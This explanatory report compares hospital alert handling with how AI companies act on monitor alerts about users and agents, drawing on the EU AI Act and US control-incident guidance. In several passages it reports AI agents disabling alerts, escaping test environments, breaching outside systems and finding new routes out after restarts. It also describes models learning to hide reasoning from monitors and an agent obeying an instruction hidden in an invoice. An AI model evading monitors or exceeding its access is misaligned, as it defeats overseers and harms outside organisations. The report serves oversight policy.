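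It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. Police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, so one more warning might have changed nothing. But the police knew this history and OpenAI knew about the conversations, and the two together were more alarming than either alone. A reviewer who sees only the conversation is poorly placed to judge how dangerous someone is, which is a reason for companies to report some cases they are unsure about to the police.

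### Specialist review, graded responses and outside audit

A specialist body between the companies and the police could filter out weak reports. OpenAI already sends its reports of child abuse material to such a body, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, although one user or image can lead to several reports.

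The same arrangement would be harder to run for threats of violence, because reviewers would have to predict what someone will do, whereas an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime. The extra review would also take time, so a company would still need to call the police directly about an attack that seemed hours away. The clearing house would be most useful for slower cases like the one in June 2025.

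Graded responses let a company act when a case is worrying but does not justify calling the police. OpenAI can already notify a teenager's parents of signs of acute distress, and in April it announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. These measures can fail in the same ways as other alerts. A report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which CNA cites, found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Graded responses are also a poor substitute for a police report if the user is determined, as the second Tumbler Ridge account shows.

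Outside audits would address the complaint that companies set and apply their thresholds in private. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, accepts that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but wants a regulator with the power and expertise to inspect companies' evidence that their safeguards work. An auditor could check whether a company applies its criteria consistently. Judging whether the threshold itself is right is harder, because attacks are so rare that a company could go years without one even with a bad threshold.

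An auditor with limited time could start with cases in which a reviewer recommended a police report and someone more senior refused. There are probably few such cases, and they are where a company's own interests are most likely to affect the decision. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the Southport Inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgement calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. If the press accounts are right, a rule that sent every such refusal to an outside reviewer within a day or two would have given someone outside OpenAI a say in the decision in June 2025.

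## What differs between hospitals and AI companies

Hospitals and AI companies act on alerts under different conditions, so some hospital findings carry over better than others. Findings that depend on arithmetic or on how people pay attention should hold almost anywhere, but those that depend on patients wanting help or on treatments being risky may mislead an AI company.

### How common the event is

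Serious misbehaviour by AI agents seems to be much rarer than sepsis, so by the same base-rate arithmetic, AI companies have even more reason than hospitals to filter alerts before a person sees them.

Measuring a monitor's accuracy is harder when real cases are rare. A large hospital treats hundreds of sepsis patients a year and can check how many its sepsis score missed. Suppose an AI company knows of only ten serious cases, and its monitor caught nine. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the company staged 500 cases and the monitor caught 450, the range would narrow to between 87% and 92%, but this estimate would apply only to cases like the staged ones. AI companies can therefore adopt the hospital practice of local testing, but they would have to test mostly on staged cases, where hospitals use past patients.

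### Learning whether an alert was right

A hospital usually knows within days whether a flagged patient got worse, but if the patient was treated, it may not be able to tell what would have happened otherwise. An AI company has an advantage here, because it can often check transcripts and network logs to see whether an agent reached a forbidden system.

The cause of a failure can take longer to find at an AI company than in a hospital. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. It wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, setting out what to do with the system while the cause is unknown. Doctors do something similar when they start antibiotics before a laboratory has confirmed an infection. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the failure, because an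 AI system can behave differently under similar conditions (Executive Gov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, summarising a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency).

Telling staff how past alerts turned out should help at an AI company, as it might in a hospital, at least when the alerts are about AI agents. It works badly for alerts about users, because if the police visit a flagged user and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the visit prevented one.

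### How fast harm unfolds and whether a response can be undone

Sepsis develops over hours, so a nurse has time to phone a doctor. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Sending alerts to a person is therefore a poor first response to a fast agent, but it can still work for slower problems, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which began two weeks after staff had investigated an alert.

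AI companies can automatically pause an agent as a first response because a pause, unlike most medical treatments, is usually easy to undo. The closest equivalent in the hospital trials was the default palliative care consultation, and its success should transfer well to AI companies.

Pausing an AI agent can still cause problems. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them split between two systems. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down much more than it needs to.

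In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in four other countries published joint guidance on adopting agents. TinyFish quotes its advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An organisation could apply this when it first decides what an agent may do. For example, an agent that drafts payments for someone to release is much easier to stop in time than one that sends them itself.

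Banning a user or reporting them to the police is more like medical treatment than like a pause. A company can restore a banned account, but it can't undo an armed police visit, so hospitals' caution about acting on false alerts applies fully to decisions about flagged users.

### Whether the monitored party reacts

A hospital can test a sepsis score on last year's patients and expect similar accuracy this year, unless its data or mix of patients changes, because patients don't try to lower their scores. An AI company can't assume this, because a user who learns which phrases trigger a review can avoid them. A model might also learn in training to omit statements that lead to a stop from its written reasoning, while behaving in the same way.

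At an AI company, good results on past cases are therefore weaker evidence that a monitor works, and a fall in alerts is harder to interpret. The company needs people who keep trying to defeat its monitors. It also has to be more careful about explaining what they measure, because it may want its reviewers to know but not its users or agents, whereas a hospital can tell everyone what its sepsis score measures.

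### Who bears the cost and who decides

Clinicians and patients mostly want the same thing from a sepsis alert. A doctor who ignores one may save a few minutes but gains nothing if the patient gets worse. At an AI company, the research team loses time and computing power when an AI agent's run stops, while much of the benefit may go to outsiders whose systems the agent would have damaged.

In the earlier example, which counted everyone's losses, a $200,000 pause was worthwhile whenever the chance of a $20 million breach was above 1%. If outsiders bear 90% of the cost of a breach, the company loses only $2 million, and a pause is worthwhile for the company only when the chance is above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, pausing is the right decision overall but costs the company more than it can expect to save. Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity narrow this range by moving more of the cost back to the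 company.

The hospital studies offer little evidence about responders who have something to lose by stopping work. The rapid response nurses at Kaiser Permanente had no patients of their own and no experiment to protect. It seems reasonable for an AI company to copy the nurses' protected time and right to escalate, but the company also needs someone who can order work to stop and has nothing to lose by doing so.

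### Duties in hospitals and under the EU AI Act

Doctors and nurses need a licence, which they can lose for serious misconduct. They must document their care, courts can examine those records, and hospitals have long-established procedures for reporting incidents. An engineer who decides whether to stop a training run needs no licence and answers to no comparable professional body.

The EU AI Act puts some duties on organisations instead. It distinguishes high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to design it so that people can oversee it, interrupt it and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias).

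The Act also gives duties to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, includes these:

- Give the job of oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them.
- Monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.
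- Suspend the system if there is reason to think that it presents a risk, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.
- Report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The requirement for authority addresses the main weakness of the nurses' role at Duke, but the Act lets each deployer decide how much authority is enough.

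Providers have to report serious incidents too. Under the 2024 text, they generally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Most of the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. A sepsis score that counts as a medical device would probably have until the later date.

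Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must already assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of human control, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The office gained enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In late August, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of these requests covered how developers monitor their models after release.

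The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that escapes from a test environment and reads a few non-public files might meet none of these conditions, even though the escape is an important warning.

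The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Much of the behaviour that OpenAI's internal monitors look for happens at this pre-market stage.

Commentators are unsure which incidents companies must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Companies can also report more than the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

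People who work with model developers can report anonymously to the regulator, the AI Office, through a tool that lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. A researcher whose managers dismiss an alert could use this tool, but it would be far too slow to stop a run.

### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their central term, "control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition does not require harm, and the guidance also covers near-misses. The unapproved messages that an OpenAI team noticed in late May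 would probably have qualified as a control incident or a near-miss.

Several of the practices address what went wrong at OpenAI:

| Stage | What the guidance recommends | OpenAI's experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Start or resume only if senior leaders accept the risk | Hacking evaluations resumed within two days in July |
| Monitoring | Keep agents away from monitors and logs | Agents turned off some alerts |
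| Response | Shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones | Agents from several runs joined the July breach; an automatic stop failed in September |
| Restart | Check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and replay the incident against them | Agents found another way out a day after the July restart |
| Reporting | Tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised | OpenAI told Australia 30 days after it discovered the Medicare breach |

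The guidance also recommends shutdown policies that cover monitor failure and tampering, and independent outside auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The auditors matter because the senior leaders who approve the restart also want the model finished.

One recommendation for AI developers has no real hospital equivalent. After an incident during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour that caused it nor makes that behaviour harder to detect. For instance, penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving could train it to avoid the monitor.

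No company has to follow these practices. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, much as courts use clinical guidelines to judge a doctor's care. The practices could then affect lawsuits and contracts even if Congress never requires them.

### Organisations that deploy someone else's AI

Most hospitals that use predictive AI buy at least some of it from their records supplier, which makes them deployers. Their experience applies well to other deployers. A bank that buys an AI agent should test it on the bank's own work, name someone who can switch it off, and expect an update to change how it behaves.

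A hospital sees both the alert and the patient, but a company that uses an agent hosted by its developer may see only part of an incident. Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent invoice. The company's records show the payment, while the developer's transcript shows that the agent was following an instruction hidden in the invoice. An investigator needs both records to understand the case. Under the US guidance, this would not count as a control incident, because the instruction came from an attacker.

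TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that the guidance leaves such companies exposed. The guidance lists where developers should monitor an agent but omits the accounts and access tokens the agent uses in a customer's systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the piece gives good examples of how late a warning can arrive. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before they hear of a breach. The Act's six-month minimum would help, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which probably won't include most coding agents.

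Deployers can cut off the model's access to their own systems if they know which accounts and tokens it holds, but they can't retrain it or stop it for other customers. Isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can work through many connected services. Participants in the NIST workshop therefore wanted contracts to cover notice of incidents and the vendor's responsibilities. In the EU, a company that builds a product on another developer's model can also complain to the Commission if it thinks the developer has broken the rules. A complaint could improve the developer's documents over time but would not help during an emergency.

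*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how a company's control decreases as its agents interact with other organisations' agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. On a shared platform, it depends on rules that the participants have agreed, and on the open internet nobody is in charge. A company could therefore respond perfectly to its own alerts and still be unable to stop another organisation's agent involved in a harmful exchange.

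An AI agent can harm organisations that don't deploy it. TechRadar counted roughly 30 cases that the major developers disclosed between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. These outside organisations had no monitor to watch and couldn't switch the agent off. By contrast, a hospital's sepsis score can harm patients only at hospitals that use it.

### Trials and incident reports

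AI companies' incident reports can show where a response failed, but not how often that happens or whether a new rule works. The randomised trials in hospitals can show whether a new rule works. The incident reports mostly describe failures, whereas published hospital evidence may over-represent programmes that worked.

There is also little outside evidence on AI systems in use. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI after release and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies.

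AI companies could run some experiments more easily than hospitals can. A developer could stage harmless alerts and randomly assign each one to a procedure that pauses the run by default or one that leaves the decision to on-call staff. If staff stopped 60% of the staged runs in time under one procedure and 80% under the other, about 80 alerts per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would put no patients at risk and could produce results within months. Staff who suspected a drill might respond unusually well, so the staged alerts would need to look and arrive like real ones.

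### Are security operations or aviation better models?

There is a strong case for learning from security operations centres, because their analysts look for rare events in software, face opponents who hide, and can often isolate a machine and reconnect it later. The US guidance builds on NIST's general advice for security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

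Aviation is an appealing comparison for different reasons. Crews train to respond to certain cockpit warnings at once, even when air traffic control has told them to do something else. Many countries also have confidential systems for reporting near-misses and accident investigators who are independent of the airlines.

| Feature | Hospital ward | Security centre | Aviation | AI developer monitoring agents |
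|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | Fairly common | Very rare | Very rare | Apparently very rare |
| Learning whether an alert was right | Usually days | Days to months, or never | Often minutes | Minutes to months |
| Speed of harm | Hours | Minutes to months | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to weeks |
| Undoing the first response | Often hard | Usually possible | Usually possible | Usually possible |
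| Monitored party may hide | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Who suffers if staff ignore an alert | The patient | The organisation and its customers | Everyone on board, including the crew | Often outsiders |
| Who responds | The treating team, sometimes with a separate team | A security team | The crew | Safety, security and research staff |

Security operations match AI development on more of these features than hospitals do. However, in an ordinary security incident someone attacks the organisation's system, while in a control incident the source is the organisation's own AI, which already has credentials and whose users want it to keep working. The agent is more like an employee who might be abusing their access. Security methods also don't explain why an agent acted as it did, which a developer needs to know before it can safely restart training.

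Security centres haven't solved the problem of getting people to respond either, since their analysts also skim alerts. But staged attacks give them a good way to test the human response as well as the detector. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes how CISA staff posed as attackers at two organisations that had asked for the test. One organisation's security centre never noticed them, even as they spread through its network, while the other's caught and isolated the first intrusion. Two cases can't show which result is typical.

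Aviation is less helpful for designing alerts. A cockpit warning usually concerns a well-understood physical danger, such as flying too close to the ground, and its logic changes slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, which can fail in ways nobody has listed. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have a much stronger personal reason to obey a warning than a researcher has to stop a run. Aviation's reporting systems and independent investigators are more worth copying, because they address AI companies' problems with sharing warnings and judging their own decisions.

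Hospitals remain a closer model than either for handling flagged users, because a mistaken police report can harm a person directly, just as an unnecessary treatment can.
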